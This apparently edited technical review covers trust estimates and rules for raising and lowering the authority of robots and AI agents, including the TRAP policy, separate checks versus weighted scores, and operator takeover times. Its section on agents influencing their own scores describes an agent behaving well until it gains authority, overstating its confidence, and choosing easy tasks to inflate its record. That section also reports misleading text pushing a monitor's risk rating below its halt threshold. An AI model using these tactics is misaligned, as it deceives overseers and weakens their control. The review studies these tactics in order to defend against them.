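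Measuring error rates requires checking whether each task succeeded, and that information may arrive late. A machine's confidence, its own estimate of the probability that it is right, is available immediately, but the designer has to check it against outcomes. If the robot succeeds in only 70 percent of the cases where its confidence is 0.9, a confidence of 0.9 should be corrected to 0.7. The correction may fail in conditions missing from the test data, such as a room full of steam.

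The program can also count anomalies, such as a camera image with almost no detail or a mismatch between the wheel and camera estimates of how far the robot has moved. This method works without a record of whether the task succeeded, but it needs a formula to turn the count into a score. With e^(−n/5), for example, where n is the number of anomalies in a minute, three anomalies give 0.55 and eight give 0.20. The 5 is arbitrary until the designer compares anomaly counts with actual failures.

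### Reliance, ratings and small samples

A program that infers human trust from reliance can mistake a change in the stakes for a change in trust. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, participants searched buildings as quickly as possible and chose their armour with advice from a robot. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Light armour therefore saved time on average only if the chance of gunmen was below 20 percent.

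Someone who believes the robot's all-clear is right 75 percent of the time should reject its advice to wear light armour if the penalty is 20 seconds, but accept it if the penalty is 10 seconds. A program that treated every rejection as a sign of low trust would score this person's trust lower in the first case, even though their trust is the same in both.

Chung and Yang warn that workload, situation awareness and self-confidence also affect reliance, so they sorted people by their trust ratings alone. Ratings avoid confusing trust with these other factors, but collecting them interrupts the task. The survivor search paused whenever 45 seconds passed without a trust report, and an operator beside a ledge could not safely pause like that. Akash and colleagues conclude that surveys are impractical for real-time control. Brain and eye sensors don't require questions, but Guo and Yang object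 that they can be intrusive or sensitive to noise.

Researchers also judge most of these models against ratings, although people may use the same scale differently. When drivers can answer only in steps of 5 on a 100-point scale, rounding alone can cause an error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models are uncertain because each person gave few ratings. Driver 1's reported workload didn't change during the first half of the drive, so the model couldn't learn how workload responds to construction zones, and its error for workload in the second half was 0.19. Small samples also add uncertainty. Jeevanandam and Jain's model fitted the ratings of nine of 16 drivers. Even if the 16 were a random sample, the share of all drivers whose ratings it fits could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

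## Rules that let trust open or close a transition

A supervising program needs a rule for which transitions its trust estimate permits. Most published rules give the machine more authority as trust rises, which is right when the estimate is a machine score but can be wrong when it measures human trust.

### Which way trust should push

An operator's trust rating of 0.9 does not show whether they have watched the inspection robot drive well for an hour or have stopped checking it. The first is a reason to let the robot drive alone, while the second is a reason to keep the operator involved.

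To tell the two apart, a designer has to compare trust with reliability. Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a machine about as much as its performance justifies. With too much trust they miss its errors, and with too little they do work that it could do better. The inspection robot's thresholds give these results:

| Human trust | Machine score | Level based on human trust | Level based on machine score |
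|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Autonomous | Manual |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Manual | Autonomous |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Manual | Manual |

A sensible guard for raising the level would require both a high machine score and a willing operator, because an operator who distrusts the robot will probably override it at once. A low machine score should be enough to lower the level, however much the operator trusts the robot.

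The difference between a person's trust and the machine's success rate is a poor measure of calibration, because the two are on different scales. In Guo and Yang's model, trust can settle below the success rate, but that gap doesn't show that the person relies on the machine too little. Behaviour is a better guide to calibration. An operator who lets the robot continue in 95 percent of cases when it is right and 90 percent when it is wrong is barely telling the two apart, regardless of how much trust they report.

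In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017) use high trust to trigger a switch from autonomous to manual planning. Their simulated robots must reach a set of goals among obstacles. Each robot's planner divides the map into cells and avoids every cell that contains part of an obstacle, so its paths are safe but often long. A human looking through the robot's camera can plan a shorter, riskier path through a gap between obstacles. The robots start with autonomous planning, and the system suggests manual planning once the operator's trust in a robot has risen enough.

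This makes sense because the robot does the driving in both modes, and the human only chooses the waypoints. The riskier mode depends on the robot following a tight path accurately, which is what the operator trusts it to do. If the robot gets too close to an obstacle, a monitor switches planning back to the safe planner. In the simulations, the robot didn't alert the operator when this happened.

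The reversal also changes what an intervention indicates about trust. In this model, a person who takes over the planning probably has high trust in the robot, whereas people who chose manual control in Lee and Moray's experiments tended to trust the automation less than they trusted themselves. A trust estimator built for one system would therefore mistake high trust for low trust, or low for high, when applied to the other.

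A weakness of the planner's trigger is that it depends on the rise in trust since the previous step, not its level. It can therefore prompt a suggestion when trust in a robot has just risen from 0.2 to 0.4, but not when trust has stayed at 0.9.

### Raising slowly and lowering at once

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule for AI agents called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. It combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

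score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Trust here is a machine score, an estimate of how far the agent deserves to be trusted. Five band edges, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the score into six authority levels, numbered 0 to 5. An agent starts at the level that matches its first score. At each later reading, the program applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, lower the level at once to the one that matches the new score, and reset the count of good readings to zero. If the new score doesn't match a lower level, the level stays the same.
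- If the score is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the present level, add one to the count. When the count reaches three, raise the level by one and reset the count.
- Otherwise, keep the level and reset the count.

Suppose an agent has trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20. Its score is 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, which matches level 3. After a failure, trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.58 and risk rises to 0.72. The score drops to 0.23 and the agent goes straight to level 1. To return to level 2, its score must be at least 0.40 for three readings in a row.

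No agent can earn level 5, because moving up from level 4 requires a score of 0.85 and even perfect signals give only 0.80. Shihab and colleagues note that level 5 is out of reach in their simulator, where the score can't exceed 0.77, but the 0.80 maximum prevents it in any other setting too.

TRAP and four other policies were tested on the same 100 simulated runs. Each run had 100 steps, with a sudden failure at step 40 and a recovery that began at step 60. One policy never changed the authority level. Another applied TRAP's rule to trust alone, and a third applied it to risk alone. The fourth, the symmetric policy, used TRAP's score and its rule for raising the level, but lowered the level by one only after three consecutive readings that were more than 0.05 below the level's lower edge. The table shows averages for the policies that changed the level, with the number of changes calculated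 from the published stability figures.

| Policy | Steps from failure to first lowering | Steps from recovery to first raise | Changes of level per run | Share of raises made during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 | 3.2 | 1% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 24% |
| Symmetric | 2.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 0% |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 3.0 | 0% |

TRAP lowered the authority level in the same step as the failure in all 100 runs. The combined score also did better than risk alone, which fluctuated so much that the agent often gained authority during the failure.

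TRAP's faster recovery is less impressive than it looks. TRAP and the symmetric policy raise the level in exactly the same way, so the difference must come from the level each one holds when recovery begins. Suppose the score falls from level 3 and settles at 0.32. TRAP drops to level 1, while the symmetric policy stops at level 2 because it needs readings below 0.30 to go lower. During recovery, TRAP makes its first raise at a score of 0.40, but this only brings it to level 2, which the symmetric policy already holds. The symmetric policy makes its first raise at 0.55.

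The run-by-run results fit this explanation. In the 99 runs where both policies raised the level, TRAP did so earlier than the symmetric policy in 34, at the same step in 65, and never later. After recovery, 56 percent of TRAP's raises came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48 percent of the symmetric policy's.

### Slow declines

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 steps. They counted how many of the 20 steps between failure and recovery the agent spent with excess authority, meaning a level above the one that matched its current score.

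| Length of decline | Fixed level | Symmetric | TRAP | Runs in which TRAP lowered the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 19.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 5 steps | 19.1 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 4 |
| 10 steps | 17.9 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 15.4 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 0 |

When the decline lasted 10 or 20 steps, TRAP never did better than a policy that keeps the level fixed. It did worse in five runs because it had raised the level before the decline began. TRAP's figures fall as the decline gets longer only because the score then takes longer to drop below the band for the agent's level. Shihab and colleagues had predicted the opposite and report that they were wrong.

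TRAP lowers the level only when the score falls quickly, however low the score is. A fall of 0.31 over 10 steps averages about 0.03 a step, well short of 0.10, so an agent at level 3 can slide to a score of zero and keep its level. This problem is visible in the rule, and model checking, an automatic search of the rule's possible sequences, would find it too. The symmetric policy compares the score with a band edge, so it eventually reacts even to a slow fall.

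A lower trigger wouldn't solve this. In normal operation, the simulator's random changes in risk can move the score by 0.03 between readings. A 20-step decline averages half that per step, so no limit on a single step can reliably distinguish a decline from normal variation. Shihab and colleagues tried triggers of 0.05 and 0.15, but only with sudden failures, where the average drop of 0.31 exceeded every trigger tested.

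The trigger also depends on how often the program reads the score. If a failure develops over one second, a program that reads the score once a second records one large drop, while one that reads it ten times a second, as the inspection robot's does, records ten small drops.

Smoothing makes the problem worse. The one-second filter described earlier moves the score about a tenth of the way toward each new reading. TRAP's score ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so the filtered score can't fall by more than about 0.1 in one step. Adding the filter to reduce noise would therefore disable the only rule that lowers the authority level.

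Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the sharp-drop trigger with a fallback based on the score itself, but they haven't tested the combination. The inspection robot already has the fallback, since a reading of 0.54 ends autonomous driving however slowly the estimate fell. A sharp-drop trigger would help it only if the designer also required several low readings before lowering the robot's authority. The robot could then wait for three readings when its estimate slips just below 0.55 but respond to a sharp drop at the first reading.

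All these results come from simulated signals. Shihab and colleagues haven't run TRAP with a real agent, their six levels grant no actual permissions, and they chose the weights and thresholds without fitting them to data.

### The same condition at different levels

Because of hysteresis, two agents in the same condition can hold different levels of authority. Shihab and colleagues built several histories ending in each of 50 conditions with scores between 0.48 and 0.55. For every condition, the highest and lowest authority levels these histories produced were three apart.

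In one case, trust was 0.68, stability 0.76 and risk 0.16, which gives a score of 0.536. One agent reached this score at level 0 and another at level 3. Part of this gap is temporary, because if both scores stay at 0.536, TRAP raises the first agent to level 2 within six readings. It then stops, because level 3 requires 0.55. Shihab and colleagues attribute the gap to the final score being too low to raise any of the agents. That is true of agents at levels 2 and 3 but not of those at levels 0 and 1, which need only 0.25 and 0.40 to move up.

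At low scores, a larger gap between agents' levels can last. An agent at level 4 whose score falls slowly to 0.10 stays at level 4, while a new agent with the same score starts and stays at level 0. Under TRAP, only a sharp drop or a recovery in score can bring them to the same level.

The inspection robot's two hysteresis bands don't overlap, so identical robots with the same steady estimate are never more than one level apart. TRAP has no such limit, so an agent's level is a weak indicator of its current performance. Reviewers therefore need to see the agent's current score as well as its level.

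### Other asymmetric rules

Several other designs for AI agents also raise authority slowly and lower it quickly, though they use different evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a professional's methods and earns authority separately for each skill. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a "fast-down, slow-up" rule. It is one person's Internet-Draft, a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and hasn't endorsed it. *HAIF* (2026) sets out procedures for teams that divide work between people and AI. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at Microsoft Azure.

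| Design | What it takes to raise authority | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling rate of human corrections, and a person's authorisation | Too many corrections, or inputs too unlike those the agent knows |
| Zagarella | A pass rate that stays above an upper threshold for a set number of evaluations | One failed check |
| *HAIF* | At least 3, 5 and then 8 work cycles at successive levels, with no critical errors | A critical error, two bad cycles in a row, too few reviewers, or any team member's decision |
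| Malik | Every performance measure above its threshold for a minimum period | Too many failures in one category of incident, or overall |

The usual argument for this asymmetry is that a missed failure does more harm than unnecessary supervision. Raising authority slowly also keeps the average switching rate low, as the dwell-time calculation showed. *HAIF* also makes the delay depend on the evidence, lowering authority immediately for a critical error but waiting two cycles for a high error rate. Ericsson's timers, by contrast, can delay both for a day.

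The asymmetry has a price when checks are imperfect. Take a system with two levels that lowers authority after one failed check and raises it after n passes in a row. If a good agent passes each check with probability p, independently of the others, the share of time it spends at the higher level works out as p^n. For n = 20, that gives:

| False failures | Share of time at the higher level |
|---|---|
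| 1% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

A reliable agent with a slightly faulty checker can spend most of its time under unwarranted restrictions. Zagarella warns that a long waiting period makes recovery from a false failure too slow, and recommends matching the period to how severe an error's consequences would be.

The draft also gives two conflicting conditions for lowering authority, so two programmers could follow it and build different systems. In one passage, a single failed check must lower authority at once. In another, authority should not change while the pass rate is between the two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.97, one failure in the last 20 checks gives a pass rate of 0.95, so authority must drop under the first rule but stay the same under the second.

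Weber and Taneja require a person to approve every raise in authority, so their agent can't promote itself. They also require a skill's correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier. This leaves a gap, because a skill that has never needed a correction can't lower its rate and so can't qualify, while a skill whose rate fell from 8 percent of outputs to 2 percent can.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have stopped checking carefully. They recommend adding occasional test cases to the work. Suppose the reviewer corrects 3 percent of outputs but catches only 30 percent of the errors planted in the test cases. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the agent's true error rate is about 0.03/0.30, or 10 percent. Without the planted errors, a reviewer who over-relies on the agent and stops checking carefully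 would make it look ready for more authority.

The correction rate becomes even less informative at the top level, where the human steps in only for exceptions and so doesn't read or correct most outputs. The rule for lowering authority then has to rely on the check for unfamiliar inputs and on automatic quality scores. Weber and Taneja's pilot study measured output quality but didn't test any promotions or demotions.

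Malik reports that, in practice, the Azure agents resolve over 90 percent of incidents in well-understood categories, with unnecessary repairs in under 5 percent of cases and no harm visible to customers. These are the company's own figures, and the paper doesn't give the underlying counts or say how often the system lowered an agent's authority.

### Separate levels for separate skills

Malik's system lowers authority for one category of incident without affecting the others, and Weber and Taneja's does the same for skills. An agent therefore can't gain authority over one task by succeeding at another. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess potential customers by itself but only draft contract terms, even during the same call. *Soei* (2026) also proposes giving coding agents a separate level for each class of task. The level drops automatically if a measure gets worse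 in later tests, for example after the underlying model is upgraded.

The drawback is that evidence about each skill accumulates more slowly. An agent with ten skills and 100 recorded tasks averages ten tasks per skill, which is too few to establish how reliable it is at any of them.

Lowering an agent's authority must also cancel permissions it has already received. Suppose a coding agent gets approval to change a file, then loses authority before it makes the change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles this by giving each period of authority a number. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the system rejects any approval with an old number. This worked in a test that presented an old approval directly to the program that enforces the rule, but the test didn't cover approvals waiting in a queue.

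### One score or separate checks

TRAP's score lets good signals make up for bad ones. An agent with perfect trust and stability and the highest possible risk scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.60, which still matches level 3, so risk alone cannot bring such an agent below that level.

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that some conditions should never be traded off in this way. His proposed Runtime Assurance Contract requires an agent to pass every mandatory check before it takes a consequential action, and a missing result counts as a failure. Averages can still help decide which component should do the work or when to ask for a review, but they can't override a failed check. In one of his examples, an agent preparing a medication order has an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. However good its record is, the agent has to refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval.

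To compare the two approaches, Zabolotnii built 174 test cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a fault, such as a write outside the permitted area, and half were legitimate. Three detectors checked for different kinds of fault. With separate checks, any alarm stopped the write. With a weighted score, the three alarms added 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 respectively, and the system stopped the write if the total reached 0.6. The weights and threshold came from an example in a software vendor's documentation.

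The weighted score let through 56 of the 63 faults that the system should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. Separate checks let through none of the 63. They missed seven of the 24 at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved a detector. They also stopped two of the 87 legitimate writes, while the weighted score stopped none.

The two methods differ because a single alarm adds at most 0.45 to the score, which is below the threshold of 0.6. Even the two smaller alarms together add only 0.55. If the threshold were 0.25 or less, any alarm would be enough, and the score would make the same decisions as separate checks. Zabolotnii proves that for any set of yes-or-no detectors, if each one is the only detector to fire in at least one case, the two methods agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. A weighted score is therefore safe in this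 sense only when its weights don't affect the decision.

Neither method can respond to a fault that the detectors miss. An AI model from another company wrote 124 more cases without access to the checks. Separate checks and a weighted score with the best possible settings each let through 35 of the 79 faults. The existing detectors should have caught 16 of those 35. Changing the decision rule made no difference because the weakness was in the detectors.

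Adding separate checks also produces more false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly block 2 percent of legitimate actions, together they block about 18 percent. This is a good reason to keep the list of mandatory checks short and use the score for gradual changes in quality.

The inspection robot could use its estimate to control ordinary transitions and also require a working camera and emergency stop for autonomous driving. If the camera failed, the robot would leave autonomous control immediately, even with an estimate of 0.90.

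### When the agent can influence its score

The rules so far do not account for manipulation of the trust estimate. An agent that benefits from authority may have a reason to behave well until it has enough, and other parties may have reasons to raise or lower its score.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this problem for markets in which reputation determines how much business people entrust to an AI agent. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also increases what the agent could gain from a single betrayal. Suppose honest work is worth 1 per period and each later period counts for 90 percent of the one before. An agent that loses all future work then loses 9, so a betrayal worth 4 would leave it worse off. If a promotion increases the value of honest work to 1.5 but the value of a betrayal to 16, the agent would lose 13.5 and gain 16. Reputation alone then no longer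 deters betrayal, and the paper shows how financial penalties can restore the incentive to work honestly.

High trust can also protect an agent from the consequences of a failure. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that may overstate its confidence so that a user will delegate a task to it. The more the user trusts the agent, the more readily she blames a failure on bad luck. If the agent's reputation would survive a failure, its best choice in this model is always to overstate its confidence. This gives designers another reason to lower authority quickly, even for an agent with a long good record.

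*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a sender whose influence depends on a trust score, and finds that the sender can't gain by repeatedly building up the score and then exploiting it. The result applies in a limit where individual interactions blend into a continuous flow. A single irreversible action, such as deleting a company's records, is far from that limit, so the result gives little reassurance about such actions.

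An agent's choice of tasks can distort its record even if every result is genuine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. An agent that succeeds at 95 easy tasks and fails all five hard ones has a 95 percent success rate. The paper suggests replacing the single score with a set of credentials, each tied to a particular context.

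Others can also tamper with the evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry of agent reputations and found that moving a typical agent's score across a trust threshold, in either direction, cost far less than the payments at stake. Misleading text can also influence scores that an AI model produces. Zabolotnii cites a system that halts any action its monitor rates 3 or higher out of 10 for risk. In tests, misleading text reduced the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below 3 in 12 of 30 attempts.

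Hysteresis offers little protection against deliberate influence on the trust estimate, because a longer count or a wider band filters out random errors, not deliberate ones. The more useful defences limit who can affect the estimate. In *The Agentic Company OS*, agents can't edit their own trust levels, and every change leaves a record. Zagarella requires the program to verify that nobody has altered the record of past checks before using it, and to treat every check in a damaged record as failed. That prevents an agent from gaining authority through a forged record, but anyone who can damage the record can still take authority away from a reliable agent.

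Even an accurate record shows only how the agent has used the authority it has had. An agent that would misuse a power it gains only at the top level may behave exactly like an honest agent at lower levels. Each level therefore needs its own limit on potential damage. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions under human control at every trust level. Similarly, the inspection robot could need its operator's approval to drive beside a ledge, even with a perfect score.

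## What a transition does to the human operator

A program can change the authority level between one reading and the next, which is faster than a person can take over. The inspection robot can drop from autonomous to manual in 0.6 seconds when its cameras fail in the steam, leaving the operator in charge of a robot they may not have looked at for several minutes.

### From alert to stable control

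When a tone alerts the operator to take over from the robot, they stop what they were doing and look at the camera picture. They work out where the robot is, which way it faces, what is near it and why it gave up control. Then they put a hand on the joystick and give a first command. Their steering corrections get smaller until the robot moves steadily. These stages overlap, and people often grab the controls before they understand the situation.

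Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the first deliberate steering or braking, which excludes the time control takes to stabilize afterwards. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, doing a visual task, facing their first takeover of the experiment, or getting only a visual alert. They also took longer when the situation was less urgent, so a slow response doesn't always mean the driver was unprepared.

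In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over from the automation when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and those who had been reading were slower.

Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Steering was steadier after handovers at regular intervals than after handovers triggered when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. This counts against returning control to distracted drivers to regain their attention.

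At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and almost a kilometre in 35. The inspection robot, at half a metre a second, covers 1.4 metres and 17.5 metres in the same times. These times come from people sitting in the vehicle, and a remote operator, who sees only what the camera shows, may well need longer.

### How long the machine has to hold on

Switching to manual control is safe only if the machine can keep the situation under control until the human has taken over. Designing for the average takeover time would leave many people too little time. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 seconds and a spread of 0.5 on the log scale, which gives a long upper tail. These values are assumed, like the others for the robot.

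| Time the machine can hold on | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 15% |
| 7 seconds | 4.5% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% |

The inspection robot can wait safely for the operator by stopping, so in manual mode it should stand still until the operator moves the joystick. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Such machines have to alert the operator while the automation can still control them safely, which is why rules for automated cars prescribe a minimum takeover period.

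The lowering threshold must therefore be high enough to give the operator time to take over. Suppose the robot couldn't stop, its estimate fell by 0.02 a second, and it could no longer contribute safely below 0.20. Lowering to manual at 0.30 would give the operator (0.30 − 0.20)/0.02 = 5 seconds. To give them 10, the threshold would have to be 0.40. The raising threshold is 0.45, so the hysteresis band would shrink from 0.15 to 0.05. That is less than two standard deviations of the unfiltered noise, so false lowerings would become frequent again. The designer would have to move the raising threshold up as well, or filter the estimate and lose about one of the ten seconds to the filter's delay.

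Shared control can help here because the operator is holding the joystick and watching the picture while the robot still does part of the steering. But it only helps if it lasts long enough for the operator to benefit. Passing through shared control in 0.3 seconds satisfies the rule against skipping levels but gives the operator no useful time.

### Acting as if another level were in force

Even an operator who has taken over in time can forget which level is in force and make a mode error, an action that would suit another level but not the current one. For example, an operator in shared control who thinks the robot is in autonomous mode may let go of the joystick and expect the robot to do all the steering. Formal analysis can find some designs prone to these errors, but only experiments can show how often people make them.

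*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments for NASA. In the first, 17 students kept two simulated water reservoirs between set levels. They also clicked on a bar whenever it turned red and pressed a key to reset any of four gauges that went too high. The computer could do the gauge task instead, and a tone and an on-screen label announced each switch the computer made.

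Either the operator made all the changes, the computer switched the gauges to automation when performance dropped and left the operator to take them back, or the computer switched them in both directions. Montgomery counted a mode error if someone pressed a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges.

| Who switched the gauge task | Average screen updates in automation | Mode errors per 100 of those updates |
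|---|---|---|
| Operator, both ways | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Computer to automation, operator back | 52.9 | 6.1 |
| Computer, both ways | 30.1 | 9.4 |

Operators who made every change themselves had by far the lowest error rate. Of the two computer-initiated methods, two-way switching had the higher rate, but it doesn't seem to have produced more errors in total, because the gauges spent less time in automation. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3.2 errors per session of monitoring when the computer switched one way and 2.8 when it switched both ways.

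The students also had a reason to avoid automation, because they earned points for resetting gauges themselves and none when the computer did it. Under the original scoring, they earned significantly more points with operator-initiated switching than with one of the computer-initiated methods, 1,714 against 1,367. When Montgomery also credited the computer's estimated resets, the scores were almost equal, at 1,872 and 1,869. So human switching reduced confusion here without clearly improving overall performance, and students who kept control of the gauges missed more of them.

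The second experiment, with 18 students, replaced two-way computer switching with a compromise in which the computer signalled when to switch, in either direction, and the operator pressed the key. If the operator ignored the signal, the mode label changed colour step by step from white to red. This time, mode errors did not differ significantly between the compromise and one-way computer switching. Montgomery suggests that pressing the key made people more aware of the mode.

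That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because no group had the computer switch both ways by itself. The claim rests on comparing two experiments with different people and slightly different tasks. Still, letting the operator confirm a change that isn't urgent has little downside. For the inspection robot, confirmation would suit a move up to autonomous better than a move down while the robot is in the steam.

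The second experiment also compared a trigger that acted as soon as performance crossed a threshold with one that, much like a counter, acted only if performance kept getting worse for two more updates. With the slower trigger, the gauges were automated for an average of 45 updates instead of 57, and people earned more points (1,577 against 1,377). Gauge detection fell only from 93.1 to 91.5 percent, and people made fewer mode errors at medium difficulty. The difference in points was again not significant once the computer's resets were credited, so the safest conclusion is that waiting did little harm and kept people more involved.

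### How short a cycle people can stand

The feedback oscillation described earlier can arise through the human as well as the robot. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995) describes a cycle in which the system automates a task when the pilot is overloaded, then returns it when performance recovers moments later. The effort of resuming the task overloads the pilot again, and the cycle repeats.

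Six pilots with an average of about 3,700 flying hours took part in a test of this effect. Each used a flightstick to keep a moving cursor on a target while also managing fuel and watching for faulty lights and gauges. The cursor task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. Each of the nine combinations of interval and difficulty lasted five minutes. In the steam, the robot's cycle had 18 seconds of shared control and 28 seconds of autonomous control, both within the 15-to-60-second range tested with the pilots.

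Scallen and colleagues found that manual tracking was more accurate with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones, though they had expected the shortest cycle to be the most disruptive. Pilots reported more time pressure and mental effort in the short cycles, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The pilots called the changes moderately distracting, and three of the five who answered the question said they couldn't perform at their best immediately after taking over.

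A further analysis showed that tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control was about equally accurate whatever the cycle length, so the extra error in the long cycles must have come later in each manual stretch. Short cycles helped by ending each stretch before accuracy had time to decline, not by making the handover easier.

Scallen and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the results support the view that very short cycles disrupt performance. The tracking scores don't support it, and six pilots are too few to settle the question. The changes also came at fixed intervals, whereas a trust estimate crosses a threshold at times the operator can't foresee. The researchers recommend a minimum time between changes, or dwell time, for each task to damp the oscillation between manual and automatic control before it becomes destructive. Their data don't show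 how long it should be.

### When the trigger misreads the operator

Many adaptive systems use an estimate of the human's performance to determine when to step in. They can get the timing wrong if the human has a plan that the system has no information about.

*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built for a simplified air traffic control task. Participants turned aircraft to keep them at least five nautical miles apart. The program detected "self-complicating" decisions, which solve one conflict between aircraft but create another. After one, two or three of these, depending on the condition, it proposed solutions for 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to reject each proposal before the program carried it out, which corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

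Eighteen students and staff took part, none of them professional controllers, and the analysis used data from 16 of them. With the most sensitive trigger, support was on 24 percent of the time. Participants gave fewer heading commands than without support, and there were fewer short-term conflict alerts. They still created about eight extra conflicts per run, compared with three when the program did everything. The study attributes most of the difference to participants rejecting the program's advice.

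The support had no clear effect on participants' overall reported workload. With the more sensitive triggers, mental demand fell slightly, but effort and frustration rose. IJtsma and colleagues infer the rise in frustration from average scores on the workload questionnaire and report no significance test for it. Acceptance fell only slightly, and participants still accepted about 85 percent of the proposals.

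Participants' comments give a better clue to what went wrong. They often put two aircraft on conflicting courses deliberately to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The program counted this as a mistake and offered a different solution. A more sensitive trigger interrupts more of these plans. Moving the threshold can't fix the problem, because the program measures the wrong thing whenever the operator plans further ahead than the program calculates.

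*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 experiments on adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025. The experiments compared manual or fixed arrangements with systems in which the machine or the user could start a change in the level of automation. Johnson reports the results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people.

| Outcome | Improvement with adaptive automation (g) | 95 percent interval |
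|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated; described as wide |

If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.35 means that a random person with adaptive automation does better than a random person without it about 60 percent of the time. For a g of 0.50, the figure is 64 percent. These gains are useful, though many people would see none.

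Johnson also finds that triggers based on the operator's state, such as workload, brought the largest gains, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance did worst, and their results varied most. This fits the air traffic study. People who know that a machine will step in when they perform poorly may feel that it is judging them, and some of the experiments reported more fatigue and anxiety with performance-based triggers. Only two studies tested manual skill afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline.

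The pooled figures deserve some caution because the paper gives them as approximations, doesn't list the 35 studies, and doesn't report how much their results varied, although its method section says it will. It also gives no figures for the comparison of triggers, so readers can't check that ranking from the paper alone.

### Two parties who can both switch

An operator and a machine may end up reversing each other's decisions if the operator can override the machine, which seems a sensible power to give when the machine can misread the operator. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, by Manolis Chiou, Nick Hawes and Rustam Stolkin, shows how this conflict develops.

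Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's robot had two levels, manual driving and autonomous navigation. A planner calculated how fast the robot should be moving toward its goal, and the switcher subtracted the actual speed. If the smoothed shortfall exceeded 0.07 metres a second, the switcher handed control to the other party. The researchers had chosen the threshold and the smoothing by replaying earlier trials to find the values that best reproduced the operators' own switches. In a small pilot test, the switcher still changed control far too often, and they dropped it.

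The rule has no separate thresholds for raising and lowering the authority level, and it's hard to see how it could, because the shortfall shows that the robot is slow but not whether the human or the software would do better. If an obstacle slows both, each handover leads to another.

The replacement used fuzzy logic with three rules. It switched only when the shortfall was large and the robot wasn't reversing, since reversing probably means the robot is recovering from a problem. The table gives average results from a simulation with 16 people and from a real building with 12. Workload is scored from 0 to 100 on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire.

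| Setting | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Switcher | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Both | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual only) | 366 s | 38.9 | – |
| Real robot | Operator | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Both | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

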